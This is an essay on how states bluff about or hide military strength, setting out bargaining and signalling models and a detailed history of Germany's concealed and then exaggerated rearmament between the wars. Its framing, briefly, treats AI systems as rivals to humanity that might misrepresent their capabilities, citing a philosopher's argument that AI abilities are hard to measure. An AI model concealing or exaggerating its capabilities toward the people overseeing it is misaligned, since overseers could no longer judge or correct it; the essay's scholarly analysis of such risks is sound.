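# Bluffing and Hiding Military Strength: The Historical Record and What It Suggests About AI

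## Why rivals misstate their strength

States in a dispute often mislead each other about how strong they are or how willing they are to fight. Political scientists call this misrepresentation, and it covers hiding as well as exaggerating. Germany did both between the world wars. In 1950 China moved an army into Korea without American commanders realizing how large it was, and in the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a missile force his country had not yet built.

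The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies political scientists' theory of war between states to humans and AI systems. He suspects that bluffing may have a larger effect between humans and AI because AI abilities are so hard to measure. The value of this comparison depends on how states misrepresent their strength.

The theory starts from the puzzle of why rivals fight when both know beforehand that war will destroy lives and property. They could agree at the start on whatever division of territory or influence the fighting would produce, and keep what the war would consume. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who foresee these losses still fail to reach such a deal. Expecting to gain by fighting doesn't explain the failure, because a settlement could have given each side more.

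### The bargaining range

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize in the war. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A with less than 0.7. So both sides do better under any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than they would by fighting.

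This set of settlements is the bargaining range. In general it runs from p − a to p + b, where p is A's chance of winning and a and b are the costs of war to A and B. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal. A change in relative power shifts the range without closing it. If A's chance were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. B would get little from such a settlement, but more than it could expect from fighting.

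Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. There must be a true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it. Leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And the prize must be divisible. This last assumption looks like the weakest, because some things are hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne, which was at the center of the quarrel that led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon replies that governments can add money or concessions on other matters, and that where they can't, domestic politics is usually the obstacle. He also treats each state as a single actor that bears its own losses. Real leaders sometimes collect the gains of a war and leave the losses to their citizens. Fearon thinks this matters a great deal in practice, but he sets it aside to see whether war can happen without it.

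Rivals can fail to reach a deal when one misjudges the other's strength. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, war would cost each side 0.1, and A would win with probability 0.6. A knows its chances, so it won't accept less than 0.5. But B thinks A would win with probability 0.3, so B values war at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and will offer A at most 0.4. No deal is possible, even though any settlement giving A between 0.5 and 0.7 would leave both sides better off than war.

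The two could still have settled if B had made a smaller mistake. If B had put A's chance at 0.5, for example, it would have offered up to 0.6. The range of possible settlements disappears only when the two estimates differ by at least 0.2, which is the combined cost of the war to both sides in this example.

Fearon interprets the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 this way. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at even if it attacked at once. Together, those estimates add up to far more than 100 percent. Japan had a much better intelligence service in the region and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its largely untested army. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, but they made no real concessions during 1903 because they thought Japan was too weak to dare to attack. Most historians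 think Japan would have compromised, but it went to war.

### Why the sides cannot simply tell each other

In the example, A can't correct B's mistake just by announcing its true chance of 0.6, because an A whose real chance was 0.3 would announce the same thing. The weaker A would gain from the lie, since B will concede up to 0.7 if it believes A is strong but no more than 0.4 if it knows A is weak. B understands this incentive, so it ignores the announcement even when it's true.

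Game theorists call statements of this sort cheap talk because making them carries no penalty in itself, whether they are true or false. In Fearon's model, one state seizes as much of the prize as it thinks it can get away with, and the other decides whether to fight. Before the seizure, the second state may announce anything it likes about what it would fight for. Fearon proved that if the announcement itself carries no penalty, and the first state does not choose its demand at random, the announcement changes neither the size of the demand nor the risk of war. If some form of words did lead the first state to take less, every government would use those words, including the ones with no intention of fighting, and the words would no longer convey any information. This result applies to a single encounter. When two governments deal with each other often on similar matters, a reputation for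 meaning what they say can become worth protecting.

In the July crisis of 1914, Germany discounted a sincere Russian warning before it arrived. On July 18 Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the German foreign office, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told Germany's ambassador to Russia that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

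Showing an enemy the forces it faces can convince it when claims about them fail. David Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* gives the example of John Wilder, who commanded a small Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, in September 1862. Wilder had already beaten off one Confederate attack and refused several demands to surrender, each backed by a claim of overwhelming numbers. By the time of the next demand, about 24,000 Confederates really had arrived, and Wilder asked to see them. A Confederate general, Simon Buckner, rode with him along the lines and let him count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle.

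States give rivals tours of their forces less often than they would if doing so carried no risk. A tour also helps the enemy learn how to fight those forces, and Lindsey argues that this gives both strong and weak states a reason for secrecy. Japan faced this problem in 1904. Russia had no reason to believe bare claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

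Governments can also take steps that a weak or unwilling state would find too expensive to copy, such as mobilizing troops or stationing them abroad. These costly signals are more credible than words, but they do not remove the danger, because the acts that best demonstrate a will to fight often make war more likely.

### Capability and resolve

A state can mislead its rival about its capability or its resolve. Capability is what the state could do in a fight, and in the example it determines A's chance of winning. Resolve is how willing the state is to fight over the matter in dispute. Fearon's model includes resolve in the cost of war, which he measures relative to the value of what is at stake. A state therefore has a low cost of war over a border province it cares about intensely, though it may have a high one over a distant island, even with the same army.

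Doubt about resolve can lead to war even when both sides agree exactly on who is stronger. Suppose A's chance of winning is still 0.6 and its cost of war is still 0.1, and both sides know this. A doesn't know B's cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.3. A could demand 0.6, which even the most determined B would accept, or 0.7, which B will accept only if its cost is above 0.1, a two-in-three chance. Demanding 0.7 gives A about 0.63 on average (two-thirds of 0.7 plus one-third of the 0.5 that A expects from war). If A wants the highest average payoff, it therefore demands 0.7 and runs a one-in-three risk of a war it could have avoided. Asking B how determined it is won't help, for the reason already given.

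Since a state can exaggerate or hide, and can do either with its capability or its resolve, there are four kinds of misrepresentation:

- Exaggerating capability: Khrushchev's missile claims between 1956 and 1962, and German displays of air power in the later 1930s.
- Exaggerating resolve: Hitler's march into the Rhineland in March 1936, with forces too weak for a war against France.
- Hiding capability: Germany's secret rearmament after 1919.
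- Hiding resolve: China in the autumn of 1950, when it concealed its decision to fight in Korea along with the troops it sent.

A state may hide its resolve even though a reputation for determination brings better terms. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany stood behind Austria, because showing it openly would have made Germany look like the aggressor to British opinion and to Germany's own Social Democrats. He even pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, didn't see the need for a stronger warning until July 29, by which time backing down had become harder for everyone.

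John Mearsheimer looked for lies between governments in *Why Leaders Lie* and found few. He was most surprised by how rarely states bluffed each other in bargaining. He counts as a lie only a statement that the speaker knows or suspects is false, or an arrangement of facts meant to suggest a false conclusion. He treats concealment separately, so hiding an army would not count. Still, his finding suggests that outright false claims about strength are the exception. This is roughly what the argument about cheap talk implies, since a state gains little from a lie that its rival will discount.

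Fearon's account is also better supported for resolve than for capability. If governments often held important secrets about their strength, leaders who met unexpected firmness in a crisis should sometimes have concluded that the enemy was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this, whereas leaders often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight. Disagreements about strength may come more from ordinary misjudgment than from secrecy, with officials reaching different conclusions from much the same facts. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, who held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, attributed the disagreement largely to national moods.

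### Rising rivals and hidden growth

Even when neither side has secrets, deals can fail because of a commitment problem, the other main cause of war in Fearon's account. Both sides may see a settlement they prefer to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no court or police force can enforce it.

The important case is a rival whose power is growing. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 this year and 0.6 in every later year, and this year accounts for a tenth of the prize's total value. If they fight, each side again loses a tenth of whatever is at stake. If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the total. If B waits, A will be able to demand 0.7 from next year on, leaving B with 0.3. Even if A tries to prevent war by giving B everything this year, B gets only 0.1 for this year and 0.27 for the rest, or 0.37, well below 0.6. A would willingly promise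 to limit its demands once it is strong, but B has no reason to believe the promise, because A will then have an incentive to break it.

An attack on these grounds is called preventive. Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, summarizes the reasoning as "better now than later" and distinguishes it from preemption, in which a state strikes because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent. The declining state need not expect an attack at all. In Fearon's version, it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival has grown stronger. The temptation is strongest when the shift in power is large and fast, or when the rival is about to cross a threshold such as acquiring nuclear weapons. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 is an example of the second case. Levy could think of no war, however, for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

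Theorists disagree about how much war is caused by secrets and how much by commitment problems. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, treats most commitment problems as problems of uncertainty. If both states could foresee how a preventive war would end, he argues, they could sign that settlement in advance, so uncertainty must be what causes the war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives commitment problems more weight and objects that secrets explain long wars poorly. That objection seems fair, since a few months of fighting ought to teach each side a good deal about the other's strength.

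When a state hides the growth of its power, both causes operate together. Its rival does not know what it is building and could not trust it to show restraint afterwards. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model the case in which a state gains power by investing in arms, which they think is how most large and rapid shifts come about. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, peace holds, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from arming. If the investment can escape notice, the state has a reason to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli, which the rival must accept or fight over. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of arming. Even a state that has built nothing is then in danger of attack, because its rival cannot tell its denials from those of a state that is arming.

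## How a bluff works and when it is called

A bluff is a claim, threat or move that implies strength or will the actor does not have. It can work only because other states make the same threat and mean it. The rival can give in, or it can call the possible bluff by resisting, which forces the other side to act or back down.

Card players face the same choice, and mathematicians first worked it out for simplified forms of poker. *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) traces such games to a 1938 analysis by Émile Borel and Jean Ville, and uses one to represent an international crisis. The version below has the same structure, with payoffs that fit a dispute over territory.

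### A game with one demand

A and B again dispute a prize worth 1. A holds 0.3 of it and B holds 0.7. A may demand that its share rise to 0.7. A strong A would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak A with probability 0.2, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A knows whether it is strong, but B knows only that A is strong with probability 0.5. If B resists, A must fight or back down, and an A that backs down loses 0.1 because it has exposed its threat as empty.

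| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no demand | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A demands, B concedes | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B resists, a strong A fights | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B resists, a weak A backs down | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A weak A backs down because fighting would bring it only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A strong A fights. It always makes the demand, since even a war leaves it with more than the 0.3 it started with. We still need to find how often a weak A bluffs and how often B resists.

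If a weak A never bluffed, every demand would come from a strong A, and B would concede, because 0.3 is better than the 0.2 it gets from a war against a strong opponent. But if B always concedes, a weak A can get 0.7 by making a demand. If every weak A bluffed, half of all demands would come from a weak A, and resisting would give B an average of 0.45 (half of 0.2 plus half of 0.7), more than the 0.3 from conceding. B would then resist every time, and a weak A would do better to make no demand. So in the only stable outcome, a weak A bluffs some of the time and B resists some of the time.

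Each side mixes only if its two options are worth the same to it. For B, let q be the share of demands that come from a strong A. Resisting gives B 0.2q + 0.7(1 − q), or 0.7 − 0.5q, and conceding gives it 0.3. These are equal when q = 0.8. Strong and weak types are equally common and the strong ones always demand, so if a weak A bluffs with probability x, then q = 1/(1 + x). For q to be 0.8, x must be 0.25, so a weak A bluffs one time in four.

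B must resist often enough that a weak A does equally well by bluffing or keeping quiet. Keeping quiet gives the weak A 0.3. If B resists with probability r, bluffing gives the weak A 0.7(1 − r) + 0.2r, or 0.7 − 0.5r. The two are equal when r = 0.8, so B must resist 80 percent of demands.

In 1,000 disputes of this kind, A would be strong in 500 and make the demand in all of them. It would bluff in 125 of the other 500. B would resist 500 of the 625 demands, which would lead to 400 wars and 100 exposed bluffs. B would concede to a strong A 100 times and to a bluffer 25 times. The probability of war in each dispute is therefore 0.4.

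B would have conceded in all 400 of those wars if it could have recognized a strong A. It fights because conceding more often would invite more bluffs. The possibility of bluffing doesn't help a weak A here, since it averages 0.3 whether it bluffs or not. If B could recognize a strong A, the strong A would average 0.7 instead of 0.62, and B would average 0.5 instead of 0.45.

Threats can be a mixture of real ones and bluffs even though governments don't decide at random whether to bluff. In Branislav Slantchev's *Military Threats*, states differ in how much they value the disputed good, and each state's valuation determines what it does. Suppose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a state makes a threat whenever its valuation is above 0.5 but would fight only if it were above 0.75. Half of the threats are then bluffs. A rival that hears a threat should raise its estimate of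 the chance that the state would fight from 25 percent to 50 percent.

### What changes the odds

A heavier penalty for exposure makes war less likely, but it doesn't make a weak A bluff less often. If the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.15, a caught bluffer ends up with 0.15, and B needs to resist only about 73 percent of demands to keep a weak A indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing. A weak A still bluffs one time in four, because that rate depends on B's payoffs, which haven't changed. Since B resists fewer demands, the probability of war falls from 0.4 to about 0.36.

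The game used by Kim and colleagues has the same property. The rate at which a weak player should bluff depends on how much the rival risks in a fight, and the rate at which the rival should fight depends on how much the bluffer risks. With their payoffs, raising the rival's stake in a fight from 4 points to 16 raises the bluffing rate from a third to two-thirds. (People in their laboratory sessions did not keep closely to these rates.)

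A's prior reputation matters more than the penalty. If B starts out believing that A is strong with probability above 0.8, neither side mixes strategies any longer. Every weak A bluffs, B always concedes, and there is no war. At 0.9, for instance, resisting gives B only 0.25 on average even if every weak A makes the demand, so B does better to concede. A weak state in this position does not need to send a convincing signal as long as its rival keeps believing that it is probably strong.

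That result is too simple for real crises, because it assumes that A knows exactly how much B minds conceding. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a defender tries to deter a challenger without knowing how badly the challenger wants the prize. If backing down carries only a small penalty and the challenger already thinks the defender is probably resolved, every irresolute defender bluffs, as in the simpler game. But the challengers who want the prize most attack anyway, so some bluffers still get caught.

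### Making a threat believable

Slantchev distinguishes whether a threat is credible from whether the rival believes it, which people often confuse. In his usage, a threat is credible if the state that makes it would carry it out. A strong A in the game makes a credible threat that B doesn't fully believe, so it needs to send a costly signal. A successful bluffer makes a threat that isn't credible, but B acts on it anyway.

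Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, divides the signals leaders use to back up a threat into two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by paying up front for something such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't carry out the threat.

A numerical example from Sawada and colleagues shows how spending up front differs from tying hands. An irresolute defender values the disputed object at 0.8 but would give it up rather than fight. If a challenger is sure the defender will fight, there is a 40 percent chance that it stays away. Passing for resolute is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the irresolute defender, and a resolute one can set itself apart by spending 0.32 on exercises or deployments. A penalty for backing down must be larger, about 0.53, to have the same effect, because a bluffer suffers it only in the 60 percent of cases where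 the challenger attacks anyway. The great attraction of tying hands is that a resolute defender never suffers this penalty, since it would fight if attacked.

Sunk costs work much better for showing resolve than for showing capability. A state that values a province highly will pay more to keep it than a state that does not, so spending can distinguish the two. In the game with one demand, however, the strong and weak types of A value the prize equally. A successful bluff gains a weak A 0.4, so a strong A would have to waste 0.4 to deter the bluff. That would leave the strong A with 0.3, less than the 0.6 it could get by going to war. Spending that also builds usable strength is different, but then the rival is reacting at least partly to the weapons.

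The best-known way to tie hands is to make a threat in public. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) introduced the idea of audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. The paper models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and backing down does more damage the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who knows he would eventually back down has a reason to do so early, so one who stays in as the potential damage grows gives the rival some evidence that he is prepared to fight.

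On this theory, leaders who are easier to punish at home can make more convincing threats. Fearon argued that this applies to democratic leaders and could help explain why democracies rarely fight each other.

Tied hands can also cause wars. If the exposure loss in the game were above 0.2, a weak A would get less from backing down than the 0.1 it expects from fighting, so it would fight a war it would probably lose. B would resist only two-thirds of demands, but the bluffers would now fight too, and the probability of war would be about 0.42, compared with about 0.33 when the loss is just below 0.2. But small penalties can be dangerous too. Sawada and colleagues find that when leaders can't create a large enough penalty for backing down, irresolute defenders bluff, and some challengers attack resolute defenders they would have left alone had they known of their resolve. In their model, war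 is then more likely than it would be if defenders sank costs.

They suggest that a government could avoid both problems by using a law or an automated system to fix in advance which visible step it will take once it learns how much it cares about a dispute. The rule would stop a government that cares little from copying one that cares a lot, so the step could involve little sacrifice. The model assumes that the government cannot break the rule. I doubt that many rivals would believe this in a crisis, when the government has the most to gain from breaking it.

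Real military moves usually combine the two kinds of signal. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a government pays for mobilization whatever happens, and that mobilization also improves its chances in a war, which makes fighting more attractive than before relative to backing down. A state can therefore commit itself by military means, without any audience at home. But each side may build up enough force to make itself willing to fight but not enough to make the other give way. They then go to war even though neither is in much doubt about the other.

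When no sane leader would carry out a threat, as with all-out nuclear war, a state can still threaten to let events slip out of control. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Slantchev gives the example of Soviet fighters that flew dangerously close to Western transport planes during the Berlin airlift of 1948–49. The Soviet Union would not have chosen to shoot the transports down, but it could raise the risk of a collision. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, denies that the Soviet Union was trying to create such a risk.

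Reiter argues more broadly that governments avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of "the wrong war". He thinks they prefer to sink costs, although *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reports almost no clear-cut cases of that either. In a theory proposed by Noam Reich, a political scientist at Yale, resolute states don't use costly signals. They stay in the crisis until the rival realizes they won't leave, and a state that invests in signaling looks hesitant. If these skeptics are right, rivals often have little more than words and past conduct to judge each other by.

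### A reputation for honesty

The political scientist Anne Sartori explained in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) how repeated dealings between governments can make their statements believable. In her theory, a state caught bluffing loses its reputation for honesty, and other governments discount what it says for some time afterwards. During that time, it can't get its way by diplomacy even when it really would fight. To avoid this, a state will often admit that a minor issue isn't worth a war, and save its threats for the issues that are.

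The punishment comes from foreign governments, so the theory does not depend on voters or on the type of regime. In Sartori's account, a state can openly give way on a small matter and keep its reputation for honesty, but it damages that reputation if it threatens and then retreats. This differs from the common idea that a state must stand firm everywhere to protect its reputation for resolve.

The game gives a rough estimate of what such a reputation is worth. Suppose A expects many similar disputes and will be strong in half of them. When A is strong, B will concede 0.7 if it believes A and force a war worth 0.6 to A if it doesn't. Being believed is therefore worth 0.1 in half the disputes, or an average of 0.05 per dispute. The exposure loss of 0.1 equals the loss from being disbelieved in two later disputes. A successful bluff gains 0.4, however, so even if every bluff eventually came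 to light, A would have to be disbelieved in eight later disputes to cancel the gain. Honesty should be easiest to sustain between governments that meet often over matters of similar size. A single very large prize makes it much harder to sustain.

Reputation can't eliminate bluffing. If a state were so trusted that nobody ever tested its threats, it could bluff with little risk of being caught, unless the truth came out some other way.

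### When a bluff can succeed

A bluff is most likely to work when the rival can't check it. Suppose B has an intelligence service that discovers A's true strength half the time, before B has to answer. B then resists every bluff it detects and concedes whenever it knows A is strong. When the service learns nothing, B needs to resist only 60 percent of demands to keep a weak A indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing. The probability of war falls from 0.4 to 0.15. If the service discovered A's strength more than 80 percent of the time, a weak A would stop bluffing, even if B conceded whenever it was unsure.

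Bluffing also works better when war would hurt B more. If war cost B 0.2 instead of 0.1, B would resist only if it thought that more than a third of demands were bluffs, and a weak A could bluff half the time. If war cost B more than 0.4, B would concede to every demand, although half of them might be bluffs. B acts on its own estimate of the cost, so a state that exaggerates the damage it could do both looks more likely to win and makes its rival less willing to find out.

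The remaining condition is that the bluff is exposed late. Suppose B concedes, later learns the truth and takes back the 0.4 it gave up, and A suffers the usual loss of 0.1. A still gains overall if it has held the extra share for more than a quarter of the prize's useful life. Delay helps a state even more if it is arming in the meantime, because it may be strong enough to carry out the threat by the time its rival discovers that the threat was empty.

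## Germany hides its rearmament, then exaggerates it, 1919–1938

Between the two world wars, Germany first hid forces it was building and later claimed forces it did not yet have. While Germany was weak, France could have sent in troops to stop it from rearming, so the German army gained by looking harmless. As the army grew and an invasion became less likely, Hitler gained more by looking dangerous, since frightened neighbors might give up territory without a fight. He switched in March 1935, when he announced an air force and brought back conscription.

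### The hidden army

The Treaty of Versailles, signed in 1919, limited Germany's army to 100,000 volunteers and abolished the General Staff that had planned its wars. It also banned conscription, tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft. To check that Germany obeyed, the victors sent several hundred officers who could inspect anywhere in the country at any time. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) counts more than 33,000 inspections before the officers left in January 1927.

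Much of the disarmament was real. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed nearly 6 million rifles and more than 13,000 airplanes. A general inspection a few years later found that it had complied in 95 percent of cases.

The army put much of its secret effort into saving things that inspectors could not easily count, such as trained officers and tested designs. Hans von Seeckt, its commander from 1920 to 1926, found places for 180 officers with experience of the air war. The Truppenamt, or Troop Office, took over much of the work of the banned General Staff.

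Seeckt turned to the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no right to go, for somewhere to practice with forbidden weapons. The Soviet government wanted German technology and training in return. German pilots trained at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, tank crews trained at Kama, near Kazan, and chemists tested poison gas near Saratov. About 120 pilots and 100 observers trained at Lipetsk. According to HistoryNet, the Germans flew aircraft across the borders at night and shipped equipment in crates marked as farm machinery.

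Inside Germany, civilian organizations provided cover for rearmament. The historian Williamson Murray notes in *The Luftwaffe* that by 1927 German airlines were flying greater distances with more passengers than the French, British and Italian airlines combined. This gave German crews practice in navigation and instrument flying, though the airlines were still far from being an air force. The Stahlhelm, a veterans' association, ran a section for fliers. Arms companies also developed weapons abroad, through firms in Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands.

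As part of the deception, German infantry units trained with anti-tank guns that looked like harmless dummies. The barrels and a few other parts were wood, but the carriages, shields and sights were steel. A British attaché worked out that if Germany had secretly made real barrels, every unit could fit them in a few hours.

Published budgets could also have revealed the program, especially after Hitler took power in 1933 and spending rose. Hjalmar Schacht, the president of the central bank, avoided this by using a shell company called the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft, or Mefo, which had a capital of only 1 million marks and did no real business. Arms makers took payment in bills drawn on Mefo, which they could exchange for cash because the central bank guaranteed them. This let the government borrow from its own central bank without the debt appearing in the budget. By 1938 the debt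 had reached about 12 billion marks.

Before Hitler, Germany's concealment hid very little usable strength. According to Burns and Urquidi's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), the army's commander told the cabinet in February 1927, just after the inspectors left, that the army had 350,000 illegal rifles and 675 guns but only enough ammunition for one day of battle. In 1931 it had ten working tanks and 70 military aircraft. Burns and Urquidi attribute most of the army's improvement in these years to things the treaty allowed, such as careful recruiting and good training.

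### What the other governments knew

Foreign governments knew about much of this. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that the German army had been producing warplanes and poison gas in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government confirmed the story. Britain and France still agreed that month to withdraw the inspectors.

Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French officer who oversaw the inspections, announced that Germany had fully disarmed. Time wrote in *Momentous Transition* that Foch "of all men best knows it is not true". The inspectors' final report went to the League of Nations in July 1927 but stayed secret until a Belgian senator had parts of it published in November 1933. The inspectors had found hidden arms and concluded that the German army was training for war, according to *Germany's Obligations*, a press summary in Papers Past.

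After the inspectors left, military attachés and spies detected violations about as well as the inspectors had. In January 1930, General George Milne, the head of the British army, listed eight kinds of violation. One piece of evidence was a section of the German defense ministry's telephone directory headed "Generalstab", the name of the banned General Staff. The British attaché in Berlin estimated that the German army had trained about 7,000 men above its limit during 1929. But Milne didn't consider the German army a threat to peace. Burns and Urquidi, who had access to captured German records, think his side judged the danger correctly.

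By the autumn of 1933 the danger from Germany was growing, and French generals had a fairly accurate idea of the size of its army. They estimated it at about 140,000 men, which falls between the two later estimates that Burns and Urquidi reproduce, 110,000 and 160,000.

In August 1933 the French government sent London a dossier on German violations, hoping to take the case to the League. The British did not acknowledge it for seven weeks. Their War Office agreed with about 90 percent of the evidence, but the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, did not want an accusation to wreck the disarmament conference in Geneva. Germany walked out of the conference in October, and Simon still wouldn't support the French. In January 1934 his ministry warned them that going to the League would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries". The French apparently let the matter drop.

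Many British officials also thought the treaty was unfair, so they found it hard to justify enforcing its terms. Force had also worked poorly in 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. The Germans responded with passive resistance, and inspections almost stopped for two years.

Another obstacle came directly from German secrecy. Simon told the French that Britain's evidence came from sources it could not reveal, so the evidence could not serve as public proof. The inspectors could have supplied such proof, but they had left in 1927.

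In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state arms in secret so that its rival won't see the buildup in time to attack. But Germany's rivals saw much of its buildup. Secrecy helped Germany mainly by keeping the evidence deniable, which made it easier for governments that didn't want a confrontation to avoid one. It is much harder to say whether France would have attacked if Germany had armed openly. After the Ruhr occupation, French leaders were reluctant to act without Britain.

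Secrecy also led some French officials to overestimate Germany's strength. In their estimates, they included members of Nazi organizations who had only part-time training and few weapons. In February 1934 Marshal Philippe Pétain told his government that Germany already had 840,000 trained men, several times the size of its actual army.

Hitler feared a preventive attack during these years. Soon after taking office in 1933, he told his generals that if France had any real statesmen, it would attack in the near future.

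Robert Knauss, an adviser who worked for the airline Lufthansa, already thought Germany would do better to frighten its neighbors than to hide its rearmament from them. In May 1933 he proposed a fleet of 400 four-engine bombers, arguing that France and Poland would hesitate to attack Germany if it could bomb their cities. But the German aircraft industry had employed only about 4,000 people that January and could not build such a fleet. Its first production program came to about 1,000 aircraft, most of them trainers.

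The hiding and the boasting overlapped a little. In 1933, when Germany officially had no air force, the Welsh journalist Gareth Jones watched thousands of young men in aviators' uniforms march across a Berlin airfield. The sight startled him (Jones, 1933), but the number of uniforms was no guide to how many warplanes Germany had.

### March 1935

Hitler timed his open breach of the treaty partly around the Saar, a coal-mining region on the French border that the League had governed since the war. Its people voted in January 1935 to rejoin Germany, and Germany took over on March 1. An open breach before then might have given France a reason to keep the region. Burns and Urquidi cite a study that compares Hitler to a first offender waiting for his probation to end.

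On March 9, 1935, Hitler announced that Germany had an air force. The air minister, Hermann Göring, promised that it would never threaten the peace of other nations, as the Ashburton Guardian reported in *German Air Force* (1935). A week later Hitler brought back conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions, or about 550,000 men.

The 36 divisions were only a plan. The army had numbered about 240,000 men the previous October and was still forming its first 21 divisions. But the announcement made any attempt to restore the old limits look like a demand that Germany dismantle an existing army. Britain, France and Italy only protested. In June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy well above the Versailles limits.

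Simon and his colleague Anthony Eden went to Berlin in the last week of March. When they asked Hitler how strong his air force was, he said it had reached parity with Britain's. Hansard (1935), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that Simon repeated the claim to the House of Commons on April 3 and added that Hitler had spoken only in general terms.

The claim of parity was useful to Hitler partly because it was hard to check. Parity could refer to front-line aircraft or to all military aircraft, including trainers. The claim contradicted the British government's figures. When members of Parliament demanded an explanation, Sir Philip Sassoon, the junior air minister, replied that accurate figures were difficult to get and that front-line strength was only one factor, according to Hansard's *Great Britain and Germany (Air Strength)*. In May a British newspaper credited Germany with 3,000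 military aircraft. The German air ministry put the number at 1,000, as the Timaru Herald reported in *Germany's Air Strength* (1935).

Whichever number was closer, many of the aircraft were of little use in a war. Erhard Milch, who ran the German air ministry from day to day, knew in 1935 that most of the models in production were already becoming obsolete. He kept building them to give the factories practice. One of the main bombers was the Junkers 52, a transport that proved inadequate as a bomber. In April 1936 the German air staff concluded from a war game that its force was still inferior to the French one. This shows that Hitler's own experts thought much less of the new air force than he wanted foreigners to think, though it doesn't settle how the force compared with Britain's a year earlier.

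A vaguer boast might have done Germany less harm, because Hitler's claim bore directly on a British promise. In March 1934 Stanley Baldwin, one of the leaders of the British government, had promised that Britain would never be weaker in the air than any country within striking distance. Five weeks after Hitler's claim, Winston Churchill reminded ministers of that promise, which they had almost broken if Hitler was telling the truth (International Churchill Society, 1935). Later in May 1935, Baldwin told the Commons that Germany's declared aim of parity confirmed the basis of British air plans (Hansard, *Defence Policy*, 1935). The government raised its target for the air force at home to about 1,500 front-line aircraft by the spring of 1937.

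Britain would probably have expanded its air force anyway, since the German one really was growing. Employment in the German aircraft industry rose from 4,000 at the start of 1933 to more than 200,000 by the autumn of 1938. But Hitler's claim that Germany had already caught up gave Britain, his most important potential enemy, a reason to start sooner.

### Putting on a show

After German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, Germany had few Versailles limits left to break in secret, and it increasingly showed its air force to visitors. Gordon (2018), in *Long-Term Deception*, argues that the British had helped by worrying about German airpower so often in public, which showed Berlin what kind of deception would work on them.

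Göring told his own side that he wanted large numbers of aircraft because they would impress Hitler, who could then use them to impress other countries. The American aviator Charles Lindbergh toured German air bases and factories several times. In September 1938 he wrote to the American ambassador in London, Joseph Kennedy, that German air strength was greater than that of all other European countries combined.

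By then Hitler was threatening Czechoslovakia and demanding the Sudetenland, a border region where about 3 million German speakers lived and where the Czechs had built most of their fortifications. France had a treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia, and Britain would find it hard to stay out if France fought. The German army held large maneuvers that summer and made sure foreigners heard about them.

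In mid-August, General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, arrived on a long-planned visit. His hosts took him to air bases and aircraft factories. In an often-repeated story, a new Heinkel fighter sped past the slow plane carrying Vuillemin, and Milch and another German general then discussed its production lines in front of him. The fighter, the Heinkel 100, had no production lines, existed only as a few prototypes, and never went into mass production.

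According to Murray, Vuillemin told his government that the French air force would last barely two weeks against the German one. Phillips (2018), in *Eighty years ago Berlin shares plummet*, gives the figure as one week.

The air force he had seen was in poor condition. On August 1, only 57 percent of its aircraft were ready to fly, and only 49 percent of its bombers. It needed 1,409 bomber crews and had 378 fully trained. Squadrons had few spare engines, because Göring had refused to devote 20 to 30 percent of production to spare parts and had put almost all of it into front-line aircraft. The air force got a respectable share of its planes ready by the end of September by cutting back on training flights, which left its crews with less training.

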